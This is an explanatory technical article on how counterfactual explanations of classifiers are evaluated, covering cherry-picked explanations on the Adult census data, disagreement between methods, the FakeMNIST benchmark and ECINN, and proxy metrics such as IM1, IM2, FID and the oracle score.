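The full-access simulation used Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The explanations came from the random mode of DiCE, a popular counterfactual method. This mode replaces randomly chosen features with values from the training data, starting with one feature and adding more until the predicted class changes. Ten seeds gave ten explanations per person, and the simulated provider avoided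 any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to minimise distance, the auditor could rerun the code and find closer alternatives. When the provider claimed to minimise the number of features changed, the auditor could find no discrepancy among the first ten people, because their reported explanations changed as few features as the best alternatives. Among the first 100 people, the auditor could find eight whose explanation changed more features than necessary.

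For partial access, Hinns and colleagues used 50 seeds for training the model and 50 for generating counterfactuals. They ran each seed once with every feature editable and once with only the non-sensitive ones, for a total of 200 runs on the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average, even though it had fewer options. This can happen because DiCE's random mode stops at the first success, so barring some features can prevent unnecessary changes. Distance and plausibility were similarly sensitive to the seed, and switching between DiCE's modes had a larger effect than switching seeds. Normal variation often exceeded the effect of cherry-picking, so one couldn't tell from average scores which provider had cheated.

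It is almost impossible to check explanations without access to anything else, because any explanation could have come from some combination of model and method if neither is restricted. The exception is when the provider claims to use a very simple model. For example, if the explanations imply a rule that approves one gender above an income of 50,000 and the other gender below it, they can't all have come from a linear model.

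These experiments cover one dataset, one type of classifier and one family of methods, and DiCE's random mode is a loose search that optimises very little. A discriminatory model would be harder to hide with a deterministic method that has a sharp criterion. I also wouldn't apply the results directly to research papers, whose authors usually have no discriminatory model to protect. But undisclosed runs are a problem in papers too, because an author can try several seeds and settings and report only the best result. Publishing the code and the winning seed lets readers reproduce that result but doesn't show how many others the author discarded. An author can also choose the metric after seeing the results, which works like the switch from counting features to measuring distance. Stefanowski observes that papers introducing a new counterfactual method generally report better performance than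 earlier methods on selected metrics.

Authors can also choose the input $x$, which the definition takes as given. But readers of a paper are better placed than Alice, because anyone can run the method on their own inputs if the authors release the code and the trained classifier.

### How far methods disagree

Having several methods available gives more explanations to choose from. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2023) measured how much the choice widens in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 tabular datasets, then explained 200 inputs per classifier with 12 methods, for a total of 192,000 explanations. Ten of the methods generate counterfactuals. The other two are SHAP, which produces attribution scores, and Anchors, which finds if-then rules under which a prediction stays the same.

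One of their cases is a 26-year-old widow from the Adult data, who the classifier predicts will earn less than $50,000. One method found no counterfactual for her. Two variants of another, NICE, changed only her capital gains, from 0 to 8,614. SEDC changed her sex, age, education, marital status and family relationship, but not her capital gains. CFproto changed ten of the 14 features, including her sex, occupation and native country. Together, the nine successful methods changed every feature except capital losses. A reader who saw only the NICE result would think that the decision depended on investment income, while SEDC's result suggests that it depended on her personal characteristics.

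Brughmans and colleagues summarise such cases with two measures. Relative feature exclusion is the share of features that at least one explanation leaves unchanged. A provider could hide such a feature by choosing a method that leaves it unchanged. This share averaged 99.6% across the ten counterfactual methods for both classifiers. Relative feature span is the share of features that at least one explanation changes. It averaged 62.1% for the random forest and 63.3% for the neural network, or 73.9% and 72.8% with SHAP and Anchors included.

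An exclusion figure near 100% is almost guaranteed with ten methods, because a single explanation that changes two features out of 14 already leaves out 86% of them. The span is a better measure of disagreement, but it also depends on how many features each method changes. For the random forest, the six methods designed to produce plausible counterfactuals had a span of 57.5%, compared with 37.4% for the four designed only to keep the change small. The span varied much more between datasets, from about 20% to 100%, and hardly at all between the two classifiers.

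Similar methods sometimes agree, although Stefanowski says that even very similar ones can produce significantly different counterfactuals. The two NICE variants that changed only the widow's capital gains were close throughout. On average, each left alone at most 17% of the features that the other changed.

Brughmans and colleagues stress that disagreement doesn't make any of these counterfactuals wrong, since each one changes the predicted class. They think it shows that a single explanation can't capture the full complexity of the decision. This is a fair defence of the individual explanations, but it leaves no way to rank the methods. Changing the predicted class is the only test that applies, and all nine counterfactuals for the widow pass it. Choosing between them requires knowing which features the classifier uses. Brughmans and colleagues doubt that synthetic data fully solves this,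 partly because synthetic datasets differ from real ones.

### Different inputs, classifiers and target classes

Even if every paper printed randomly chosen results, readers couldn't compare the figures in two papers, because the tasks differ. Turning a handwritten 4 into a 9 takes one extra stroke, while turning it into a 0 means redrawing most of the digit. A method shown on the first task will look more precise than one shown on the second, even if it is worse. The classifier matters too, because some classifiers change their output after a tiny change to the image and others only after a large, visible one.

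Scores cannot rank methods either when each paper produces its own. Hvilshøj and colleagues complain that most metrics appear in isolation, because a paper scores its new method on one metric and compares it with methods that were scored on others. Their own experiments show how hard it is to keep everything else equal. They compared three methods, two of which explained the same convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier. The third uses a single network both to classify images and to generate counterfactuals, so it had to explain a different classifier. They concede that differences in the results may come from the architectures. This did less harm than it would have in a comparison meant to rank the methods, since their aim was to test the metrics. They did choose the target class fairly, by drawing one at random for each input.

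Two benchmarks give conflicting results for the method of Wachter and colleagues. Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI*, tested four methods on up to five datasets with three kinds of classifier. For each combination they picked 20 test inputs at random and ran the method five times on each. Wachter's method came last. On a diabetes dataset it changed all eight features on average, and its counterfactuals were the furthest from the inputs. But Furman and colleagues, in their 2026 *CEL* benchmark, list it among the methods that produce closer counterfactuals. The set-up may explain the conflict. In Moreira and colleagues' results for a breast-cancer dataset, the method's average distance is 24.84 for the decision tree, the random forest and the neural network alike, which is strange because the search is supposed to depend on the classifier.

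*CEL* is an attempt to remove such differences. Furman and colleagues warn that when set-ups vary, an apparent advance "may reflect experimental configuration" instead of a better method. Their benchmark therefore fixes the following for all 14 methods:

- the 18 datasets, how they are split for training and testing, and how the features are scaled and encoded
- the models to explain, which for classification are a logistic regression and a small neural network
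- the constraints on which features may change
- the target class, and for datasets with more than two classes, a single pair of classes
- the definitions of the metrics

Under these conditions, no method was best on every measure. Among the methods that explain individual inputs, DiCE changed the fewest features and CADEX stayed closest to the input. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which are built on generative models, produced some of the most plausible counterfactuals. Users who know which of these properties matters to them can choose a method on that basis. But because *CEL* relies on proxy metrics, it can show that DiCE changes few features but not whether those features are the relevant ones.

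### What examples are good for

Moreira and colleagues make the best case I know of for looking at examples alongside the numbers. On the diabetes data with a decision tree, Growing Spheres had the best scores for proximity and sparsity. On average, its changes added up to 0.04, compared with 0.63 for DiCE, and it changed 1.25 features, compared with DiCE's 1.53. They took one 34-year-old patient whom the tree classified as diabetic and traced her path through the tree alongside the path of each counterfactual.

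According to Growing Spheres, she would not have diabetes if she were 39. Wachter's method added 47 years to her age and ten to her number of pregnancies, and nearly doubled her body mass index, from 34 to 67. DiCE reduced her skin fold thickness from 33 to 9.9, which at least has some medical connection to diabetes through insulin resistance. The distance and sparsity scores do not distinguish a change in age from a change in skin thickness.

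One example is enough to prove that a method sometimes gives absurd advice, and nobody has to devise a metric first. Once someone notices that a method's advice to patients includes growing older, it is easy to count how often this happens. A hand-picked failure is therefore more useful than a hand-picked success, because whether a method works well depends on how often it succeeds.

The patient's case still can't show which method is better. It is only one case, and the comparison was uneven because DiCE was set to keep age and pregnancies fixed and Growing Spheres was not. It also isn't clear that the Growing Spheres explanation is wrong. The tree splits on age at that point, and adding five years changes its prediction. Moreira and colleagues call the explanation erroneous because it makes no sense as advice to a patient, but it describes the classifier accurately and would be useful to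 someone checking the tree for odd behaviour.

A paper can avoid most of these problems and still include pictures. Authors should draw the inputs at random, using a seed fixed in advance, and show every result, including the failures. If the figure omits some results, the caption should give the total number of attempts. For methods that involve chance, Hinns and colleagues recommend declaring the set of seeds beforehand or averaging over several. They also want providers to state the computing budget, preferably in iterations, because a longer search may find a better counterfactual. For a figure, this means showing one result per input, without rerunning the method to replace poor ones. Hand-picked examples can go in a separate figure labeled as such, and the worst failures are the most useful to include there.

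Every method should also get the same inputs, the same classifier and the same target classes. This makes the comparison fair, and it makes a small sample more informative because inputs that are easy or hard for both methods don't affect the result. Suppose methods A and B are tested on the same 20 inputs. Both succeed on nine, both fail on six, and only A succeeds on the other five. If the methods were equally good, the chance that A would be the one to succeed on all five would be 1 in 32.

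This calculation assumes that someone can tell a success from a failure. The flip rate measures only part of success, so a person also has to look at each picture and decide whether the right features changed.

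## FakeMNIST: images whose class is set by one corner pixel

With FakeMNIST, a program can check whether the right features changed, without anyone judging the images by eye. Hvilshøj and colleagues built it in 2021 to test ECINN. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They gave every image a random new label from 0 to 9 and marked it in the top-left corner. The top ten pixels of the left-hand column stand for the ten labels, and only the one for the image's label is white. An image labelled 5 has a white sixth pixel, whatever digit the handwriting shows.

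The digit is therefore irrelevant to the class, and a classifier that used only the handwriting would be right one time in ten. The ten corner pixels, 1.3% of the image's 784, are enough to classify every image correctly. Hvilshøj and colleagues argued that a counterfactual for a well-trained classifier should change only those pixels, and that the classifier should assign equal probability to all ten classes if the corner is blank.

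### From label 3 to label 7

To go from label 3 to label 7, a counterfactual should switch off the fourth pixel and switch on the eighth. These two pixels are the relevant set for this pair of classes, since the other eight corner pixels are black in both. Suppose a method makes both changes and also alters 18 pixels of the digit. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{2}{20} = 0.10, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{2}{2} = 1.$$

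Changing 20 of the 784 pixels at random would give an average precision of 2/784, or 0.0026, and an average recall of 0.026. It would change both relevant pixels about once in 1,600 attempts. The method's precision is 39 times the chance level, so it has clearly found the pixels that matter. But when so few features are relevant, a method can easily beat chance and still explain the class poorly. Nine-tenths of this method's changes have nothing to do with the class, and a viewer who saw the digit change would think that the handwriting mattered.

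Using all ten corner pixels as the relevant set would distort the score. A correct counterfactual needs to change only two of them, so its recall would fall to 2/10, and a method that lit the wrong corner pixel would lose no precision.

One advantage of FakeMNIST is that every pair of labels is equally far apart, since changing the label always means turning one pixel off and another on. The distances between real digits vary. *Does Target Class Matter?* (Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on every target class in MNIST. One of them, PIECE, turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts, but a 4 into a 0 in only 21%.

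### How ECINN moves the dot

ECINN works only with classifiers that are invertible neural networks. Every layer of such a network has an exact inverse, so each image has its own vector of internal values, called its latent vector, and running the network backwards on that vector recovers the image. An ordinary image classifier discards most of the image, so many different images produce the same output. In this section, $f$ is the network that maps an image $x$ to its latent vector $z = f(x)$.

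Training arranges the latent vectors of each class $y$ in a bell-shaped cloud around a centre $\mu_y$. All the clouds have the same spread in every direction, so if the classes are equally common, an image's most probable class is the one whose centre is nearest to its latent vector $z$. The training objective combines predicting labels with modelling what the images look like. The resulting classifier had an error rate of 0% on FakeMNIST.

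ECINN then generates a counterfactual from class $p$ to class $q$ in three steps:

1. Run the training images through the network, group them by predicted class, and average the latent vectors in each group. Call the averages $\bar\mu_p$, $\bar\mu_q$ and so on.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get the direction from $p$ to $q$, $\Delta_{p,q} = \bar\mu_q - \bar\mu_p$.
3. Add a multiple $\alpha$ of this direction to the input's latent vector and run the network backwards:

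$$x' = f^{-1}\big(f(x) + \alpha\,\Delta_{p,q}\big).$$

Averaging should keep the digit from changing, because the FakeMNIST images labelled 3 show all ten digits in roughly their usual proportions, and so do the images labelled 7. Whatever the latent vectors encode about handwriting should therefore be about the same in both averages and cancel in the subtraction, leaving only the dot.

ECINN computes the averages only once, so each counterfactual takes one pass forwards and one backwards. On ordinary MNIST this took 0.0025 seconds, compared with 21.6 seconds for the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues. But ECINN can't explain an existing classifier built in the ordinary way.

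The multiple $\alpha$ determines how far the image moves. ECINN uses two values. The smaller, $\alpha_0$, puts the latent vector exactly on the boundary between the two classes, where it is equally far from both centres. Because all the clouds have the same shape, this boundary is flat, and $\alpha_0$ has an exact formula:

$$\alpha_0 = -\frac{w^{\top}z + b}{w^{\top}\Delta_{p,q}}, \qquad w = \mu_q - \mu_p, \qquad b = -\tfrac12(\mu_p+\mu_q)^{\top}w.$$

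This gives the tipping-point counterfactual. The larger value, $\alpha_1$, gives the convincing one and is set by a rule of thumb. The March 2021 preprint used $\alpha_1 = \tfrac45 + \tfrac12\alpha_0$. Hvilshøj and colleagues changed it to $\alpha_1 = \alpha_0 + \tfrac45(1-\alpha_0)$ in the conference version later that year.

A one-dimensional example shows how the two rules differ. Suppose class $p$ is centred at 0 and class $q$ at 10, the averages coincide with the centres, and the input is at 1. Then $\alpha_0$ is 0.4, which moves the input to 5, halfway between the centres. The older rule gives $\alpha_1 = 1$ and moves the input to 11, past the target's centre, while the newer rule gives $\alpha_1 = 0.88$ and moves it to 9.8. Neither rule guarantees that the classifier will assign the target class, though Hvilshøj and colleagues observed that the classifier did so in practice.

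Their FakeMNIST figure shows one randomly drawn image with label 0 and its counterfactuals for the other nine labels. In the convincing counterfactuals, the dot moves down the column as the target label rises, reaching the tenth pixel for label 9, while the digit looks unchanged. The classifier gives each of these images a probability of 1.000 for its target label. In the tipping-point counterfactuals, the dot has almost disappeared, which fits the expectation that a blank corner gives no evidence for any class.

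A tipping-point counterfactual from 3 to 7 would thus erase the fourth pixel without lighting the eighth. Its precision would be 1 and its recall 1/2. Nobody could say whether the counterfactual was correct, because the rule that generated the data assigns no class to an image with a blank corner.

One image is weak evidence, even if Hvilshøj and colleagues drew it at random. They knew which pixels were relevant, so they could have computed precision over the whole test set, but FakeMNIST came with no metric.

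### The Label Variation Score

In October 2021, Hvilshøj and colleagues added a metric, the Label Variation Score. It uses extra classifiers, which they call oracles, trained separately from the one under explanation. Each oracle predicts one kind of label. A FakeMNIST image has two kinds: the new label in the corner, and the original MNIST label for the digit. The score measures how far each oracle's prediction moves between the input and the counterfactual. For label type $l$ and a set of inputs $X$,

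$$\text{LVS}_l = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} d_{JS}\big(o_l(x)\,\|\,o_l(x')\big),$$

where $o_l(x)$ is the oracle's list of probabilities for the possible labels, and $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two such lists differ. For lists $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, it is

$$d_{JS}(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac12\sum_k P_k\log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac12\sum_k Q_k\log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}.$$

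*PolyGraph Discrepancy* (2025), a paper on evaluating generated graphs, notes that the result always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the prediction stays the same and 1 if the oracle goes from being certain of one label to being certain of another. On FakeMNIST, a good counterfactual should score close to 1 for the corner label and close to 0 for the digit label.

The oracles are separate because Hvilshøj and colleagues assume that tiny adversarial changes exploit the quirks of one network and have little effect on another. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) relies on the same idea when it discards any flip that an independently trained classifier does not reproduce.

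Hvilshøj and colleagues compared three methods published between 2017 and 2021. For the gradient method, they applied Wachter and colleagues' method directly to pixels and left out the scaling by each feature's typical variation, because all pixels have the same range.

The prototype-guided method (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) also searches by gradient but adds an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. One extra term penalises images that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, and another pulls the compressed image towards a prototype, a typical compressed image of the target class. The third method, the generative one, is ECINN with convincing counterfactuals.

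ECINN scored high on the corner label and zero on the digit label. The other two methods scored lower on the corner label and high on the digit label, so their changes often affected which digit an independent classifier recognized. These scores exclude failed attempts, which probably makes the two weaker methods look better than they are. The gradient method changed the explained classifier's decision in 68% of attempts, the prototype-guided method in 84%, and ECINN in 100%.

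The prototype-guided method may have altered the digits because of its prototypes. Each FakeMNIST class contains all ten digits, so a prototype that averages several images of a class may well blend different digits. Pulling an image towards that blend would change the handwriting much more than the corner. The autoencoder doesn't help, because reconstructing a single white pixel badly adds almost nothing to its reconstruction error.

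This can't explain the digit changes made by the gradient method, which has no prototype and penalizes every change. If the classifier's output didn't depend on the digit, a gradient search starting from the input would leave the digit unchanged. The changes therefore suggest that this classifier did respond to the handwriting, at least on slightly altered images unlike any in its training data. They are irrelevant under the data ground truth, but some of them may be relevant under the model ground truth. A low error rate on ordinary FakeMNIST images doesn't settle this, because it doesn't measure how the classifier treats altered ones.

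### Moved predictions and changed pixels

The Label Variation Score and pixel-level precision detect different errors. The table gives both scores for five possible edits to an image of a handwritten 4 whose label is 3, where the target label is 7. We assume that both oracles are accurate and confident, and that the corner oracle assigns equal probability to all ten labels when the corner is blank.

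| Edit | Precision | Recall | Score on corner label | Score on digit label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the dot to the eighth pixel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, and thicken the 4 by 18 pixels | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, but use the 18 pixels to turn the 4 into a 9 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move the dot to the sixth pixel | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Erase the dot | 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0 |

Precision penalises thickening the 4 as much as turning it into a 9. The score on the digit label distinguishes the two changes, but it doesn't detect the thickening at all because stroke thickness isn't labelled. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that the metric can't measure changes in unlabelled attributes.

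Moving the dot to the sixth pixel produces an image of class 5 instead of the target class, yet both Label Variation Scores are perfect. The divergence measures how far a prediction moved but not whether it moved towards the target. Restricting the average to valid counterfactuals doesn't necessarily fix this, because the paper's formula for validity accepts any change of class. Checking the target on FakeMNIST doesn't require a trained oracle, since a few lines of code can find the white pixel and read off the class.

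The main advantage of the Label Variation Score is that it doesn't require knowing where the relevant pixels are, so it also works on photographs of faces that carry several labels. Unlike pixel-level precision, it also needs no threshold, and the choice of threshold could greatly change ECINN's precision. Hvilshøj and colleagues measured distance by adding the sum of the absolute changes to the Euclidean distance. If pixel values span a range of 1, moving the dot and changing nothing else gives $2 + \sqrt{2}$, or about 3.4, but ECINN's average was 6.8. If the excess came from equal changes to the other 782 pixels, each would change by about 0.004, roughly one of the 255 steps between black and white, which is too small to see in a figure. Precision would then be 1 with a threshold of 0.05, but 2/784 if every nonzero change counted, the same as for choosing pixels at random.

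### Weaknesses of the test

ECINN may have scored better partly because it explained an invertible network, while the other two methods explained an ordinary convolutional one. The invertible network learned to model whole images as well as classify them, which may have made it less sensitive to odd changes in the handwriting.

In the bachelor's thesis *Flow-based counterfactuals for interpretable graph node classification*, Ohly (2022) removed this difference by running ECINN and the gradient method on the same invertible classifier. The data were again synthetic, with known relevant features, but were not images. Convincing ECINN counterfactuals changed 43.7% of the relevant features and 0.025% of the irrelevant ones. The gradient method changed 10.9% of the relevant features and 7.9% of the irrelevant ones, and found a counterfactual in only 67.5% of its attempts.

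Ohly also ran the gradient method on an ordinary classifier. On a simplified version of the data, the method changed 30% of the relevant features and 12.2% of the irrelevant ones with this classifier, compared with 10.9% and 4% with the invertible one. The choice of network clearly affects the scores, but ECINN also did better than the gradient method when both used the same network. That result gives some support to the FakeMNIST ranking, though it comes from one small dataset, and Ohly found that even slight changes to the gradient method's settings could make its counterfactuals worse.

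Another weakness is that the relevant region is tiny and always in the same place. Moving the dot from the fourth pixel to the eighth is the same edit for every image, which suits a method that adds the same kind of shift to every latent vector. Turning a 4 into a 9 takes a different edit for each person's handwriting, and FakeMNIST can't test whether a method can make such edits. Bender and colleagues later tested newer methods, including diffusion models, with a somewhat more natural mark, a copyright tag inserted at a known position in photographs of faces.

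On FakeMNIST, the correct counterfactual changes two isolated pixels, but Hvilshøj and colleagues list one-pixel changes, of the kind used in adversarial attacks, as an example of an unrealistic counterfactual. A method designed to avoid such changes and alter only larger shapes would fail this test, even if it explained ordinary photographs well.

FakeMNIST assigns labels at random, so the digit is independent of the label. This makes it certain which features are relevant, but it also makes the task easier for ECINN. ECINN relies on irrelevant information cancelling out in the class averages, and random labels almost guarantee that it will. If most images labelled 3 had also shown a handwritten 3, the averages would have differed in handwriting too, and ECINN would probably have changed the digit along with the dot. The classifier might also have learned to use the digit, in which case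 changing it would have been a faithful explanation.

Labels in real data often occur together in this way. Hvilshøj and colleagues trained one face classifier to detect lipstick and another to detect heavy makeup, then used ECINN to map the pixels that mattered to each. Apart from their sign, the two maps were almost identical, and the one for lipstick covered the whole face. They concluded that the lipstick classifier had learned to detect makeup in general. This is plausible, since the two labels nearly always occur together, but they could not check the map because nobody knew which pixels the classifier used.

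## Scores that do not need known features, tested on digits and faces

Nobody can list the relevant pixels in a photograph of a face, so researchers working with such images score counterfactuals with proxy metrics. There would be little need for synthetic data if methods with good proxy scores reliably changed the right features. In 2021, Hvilshøj and colleagues compared four existing proxies and one of their own on the gradient method, the prototype-guided method and ECINN. They used FakeMNIST (in which one corner pixel sets the class), ordinary MNIST and CelebA-HQ (photographs of faces).

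### How the five scores work

The elastic-net distance is the one already used for ECINN on FakeMNIST, the sum of the absolute pixel changes plus their Euclidean length:

$$\text{EN}(x,x') = \|x-x'\|_1 + \|x-x'\|_2.$$

This rewards any small change, whatever its content. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) had used a version that weights the first term and squares the second, so distances from the two papers aren't comparable.

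The same 2019 paper introduced IM1 and IM2, which estimate plausibility with autoencoders. An autoencoder that has only seen 7s learns to reconstruct 7s well and other digits badly. Let $AE_p$ and $AE_q$ be autoencoders trained on the original class and the target class, and $AE$ one trained on all classes. Then

$$\text{IM1}(x') = \frac{\|x'-AE_q(x')\|_2^2}{\|x'-AE_p(x')\|_2^2+\epsilon}, \qquad \text{IM2}(x') = \frac{\|AE_q(x')-AE(x')\|_2^2}{\|x'\|_1+\epsilon},$$

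where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. IM1 is below 1 when the target-class autoencoder reconstructs the counterfactual better than the original-class one. IM2 is low when the target-class autoencoder and the general one produce similar reconstructions. Van Looveren and Klaise take this to mean that the counterfactual fits the target class as well as it fits the data as a whole.

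Two counterfactuals for images of a 5 illustrate both scores. One has the target class 3 but still looks like a 5, with an IM1 of 1.81 and an IM2 of 0.15. The other is a recognisable 6, with an IM1 of 1.04 and an IM2 of 0.12. Even the recognisable 6 has an IM1 above 1, so the autoencoder for 5s reconstructs it slightly better than the autoencoder for 6s.

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares whole sets of images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it to evaluate image generators. A trained image network turns each image into a list of internal values, called an embedding. If the embeddings of the test images have mean $\mu_1$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_1$, and those of the counterfactuals have $\mu_2$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

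$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2 + \text{tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\sqrt{\Sigma_1\Sigma_2}\big).$$

With only one number per image, FID would reduce to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations. A method therefore gets a better FID when its counterfactuals have about the same average and spread as real images. The usual embedding network, Inception V3, takes images of 299×299 pixels. Hvilshøj and colleagues had images of 64×64 pixels or smaller, so they used the 256 values in the last hidden layer of a convolutional network identical to the one being explained.

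The fifth score, which they proposed themselves, is the oracle score. It is the share of counterfactuals $C$ on which the explained classifier $f$ and a separately trained classifier $o$, the oracle, agree:

$$\text{Oracle} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x'\in C} 1_{[f(x')=o(x')]}.$$

It rewards changes that also work on a second network, and so should penalise adversarial ones.

### Three methods on three datasets

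Higher is better for the flip rate and the oracle score, and lower is better for the rest. As before, all scores but the flip rate exclude failed attempts. The paper gives no flip rates for MNIST.

| Dataset | Method | Flip rate | EN | IM1 | 100 × IM2 | FID | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeMNIST | Gradient | 68.1% | 11.60 | 1.22 | 0.49 | 252.5 | 88.3% |
| FakeMNIST | Prototype-guided | 84.1% | 47.38 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 309.95 | 55.5% |
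| FakeMNIST | ECINN | 100% | 6.81 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 99.98% |
| MNIST | Gradient | – | 16.07 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 50.23 | 73.4% |
| MNIST | Prototype-guided | – | 42.76 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 308.43 | 37.7% |
| MNIST | ECINN | – | 99.17 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 90.73 | 93.1% |
| CelebA-HQ | Gradient | 96.1% | 147.04 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 205.59 | 82.8% |
| CelebA-HQ | Prototype-guided | 81.1% | 344.02 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484.08 | 32.8% |
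| CelebA-HQ | ECINN | 99.3% | 684.26 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98.35 | 89.9% |

On FakeMNIST, ECINN scores best on every measure, which agrees with the result from the known features. Someone who tested the proxies only on this dataset would conclude that they work.

On MNIST, ECINN's images are by far the furthest from the originals, although they look most like the target class. The distance ranking reverses between FakeMNIST and MNIST because the correct change differs in size. On FakeMNIST it is two pixels, so any method that also alters the digit changes the image more than necessary. On MNIST the digit determines the class, and turning a 7 into a 0 requires redrawing most of the digit.

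The distances are easier to picture as numbers of pixels. Switching $k$ pixels fully between black and white gives a distance of $k+\sqrt{k}$. ECINN's average distance on MNIST is equivalent to switching about 90 pixels, the prototype-guided method's to about 37, and the gradient method's to about 13. The ink in an average MNIST digit adds up to roughly 100 white pixels. Changing the equivalent of 13 pixels may be enough to close the loop of a 9, but it can't turn most digits into most others. Many of the gradient method's successes must therefore be images that the classifier assigns to the target class but a person would not. Hvilshøj and colleagues show one such case, in which two counterfactuals are meant to turn a 7 into a 9. The one that still looks like a 7 has about a tenth of the distance of the one that looks like a 9.

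A small distance is therefore good only if the necessary change is small, and on real data an evaluator doesn't know how large that change is.

### Low FID without realistic changes

The gradient method also had a better FID than ECINN on MNIST, 50.23 against 90.73, although the target digit is hard to recognise in its images. The paper's text extends this finding to the prototype-guided method, but the reported FID for that method is 308.43, much worse than the other two. On faces, ECINN had the best FID, which matches how the images look.

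The result on MNIST is partly due to FID comparing the set of counterfactuals with the set of inputs. A method that returned every input unchanged would have an FID of zero, since the two sets would be identical. Counterfactuals that differ from their inputs by a few faint pixels have an FID close to zero. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) makes the same point about faces, where counterfactuals share most of their pixels with the originals, and describes a remedy called split FID. It divides the originals and the counterfactuals into two halves, compares the counterfactuals from one half with the originals from the other, and averages over ten random splits. This removes the advantage of sharing pixels with the comparison images, but a method that returned every photograph unchanged would still score as well as a set of real photographs.

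The embedding network may also miss small changes. According to *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026), networks trained to recognise objects learn to ignore variations in texture and sharpness that people notice. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reports that FID can therefore rate generated images as more realistic than real photographs, even though people can still clearly tell them apart. Measured against the training images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, real held-out photographs have an FID of 1.68, while many recent generators score about 1.5 or less.

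FID also depends on how the images are processed. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which resizing the same images by a different method changed the score by several points. FID compares sets of images, so it does not account for which counterfactual belongs to which input. Hvilshøj and colleagues note that a good image generator could score well by producing realistic pictures unrelated to the inputs.

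### IM1 and IM2 on faces and black images

The task on CelebA-HQ was to add makeup to a face or remove it. IM1 was 0.98 for the gradient method, 0.99 for the prototype-guided method and 1.03 for ECINN. The scores are nearly equal, and ECINN ranks last even though its images are the most realistic. IM2 gives the same order, with values from 0.47 to 0.53 after multiplying by 100.

A likely reason is that makeup accounts for very little of a photograph. An autoencoder trained on faces with makeup and one trained on faces without it will make similar errors in reconstructing hair, background and lighting. Suppose these errors add up to 50 for each autoencoder, and lipstick adds 1 to the error of the one trained without makeup. A perfect counterfactual that added lipstick would then have an IM1 of 50/51, or 0.98, while the unchanged face would score 50/50, or 1. Digit classes differ in most of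 their ink, so good and bad scores can be much further apart.

Some classes are also easier to reconstruct than others. In one MNIST example, one counterfactual turns a 1 into a 7 and another turns it into a 0. The two look about equally realistic, but the 7 has half the IM1 of the 0. Hvilshøj and colleagues suspect that the 0 scores worse because it contains more white pixels. They recommend using IM1 only for averages over many images. ECINN had the best average IM1 on MNIST.

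Under IM2, an almost completely black image scored better than a legible 8, and darkening the pixels generally lowered, and so improved, the score. Both autoencoders reconstruct a black image in much the same way because it contains so little, which makes the numerator small. The denominator, $\|x'\|_1$, should compensate but does not, because these experiments scaled the pixels from −0.5 to 0.5. A black pixel is then −0.5, so an all-black image has a norm of 784 × 0.5, or 392. A black-and-white digit has the same norm, since each white pixel also contributes 0.5.

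If pixels run from 0 to 1 instead, black pixels contribute nothing and the norm of a typical digit falls to about 100. The same difference between reconstructions then gives an IM2 about four times as high. Hvilshøj and colleagues rescored the same MNIST counterfactuals on this scale with newly trained evaluation networks. IM2, again multiplied by 100, rose from 0.55 to 2.46 for the gradient method, from 0.53 to 1.94 for the prototype-guided method, and from 0.17 to 1.47 for ECINN. The first two increases are close to fourfold, as expected from the smaller norm. The increase for ECINN is almost ninefold, so the new autoencoders must have affected it as well.

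ECINN has the best IM2 on either scale. But a reader could easily conclude that the prototype-guided method is better by comparing its 0.53 from a paper that used the first scale with ECINN's 1.47 from a paper that used the second. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that two published papers, one of them by Van Looveren and Klaise, had used different scales and reported IM2 scores about ten times apart. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) used both scales in one comparison, 0 to 1 for its own method and −0.5 to 0.5 for the prototype-guided one. It reported IM1, which has no such norm in its denominator and changed much less in the rescoring.

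In 2021 there were no public autoencoders for computing these scores, so every team had to train its own, and the scores would not have been comparable even on an agreed scale. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of explanation metrics, notes that training an autoencoder for each class also takes a lot of computation. Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed a common set of evaluation networks with a fixed scale, and retrained their own ten times to see how much chance affected the scores. The differences between the methods on MNIST remained, though all ten had the same architecture.

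### Second classifiers and the Label Variation Score on faces

Of the five scores, only the oracle score ranked ECINN first on all three datasets. It also revealed a weakness in the prototype-guided method on faces, where the second classifier agreed with only a third of the method's successful flips.

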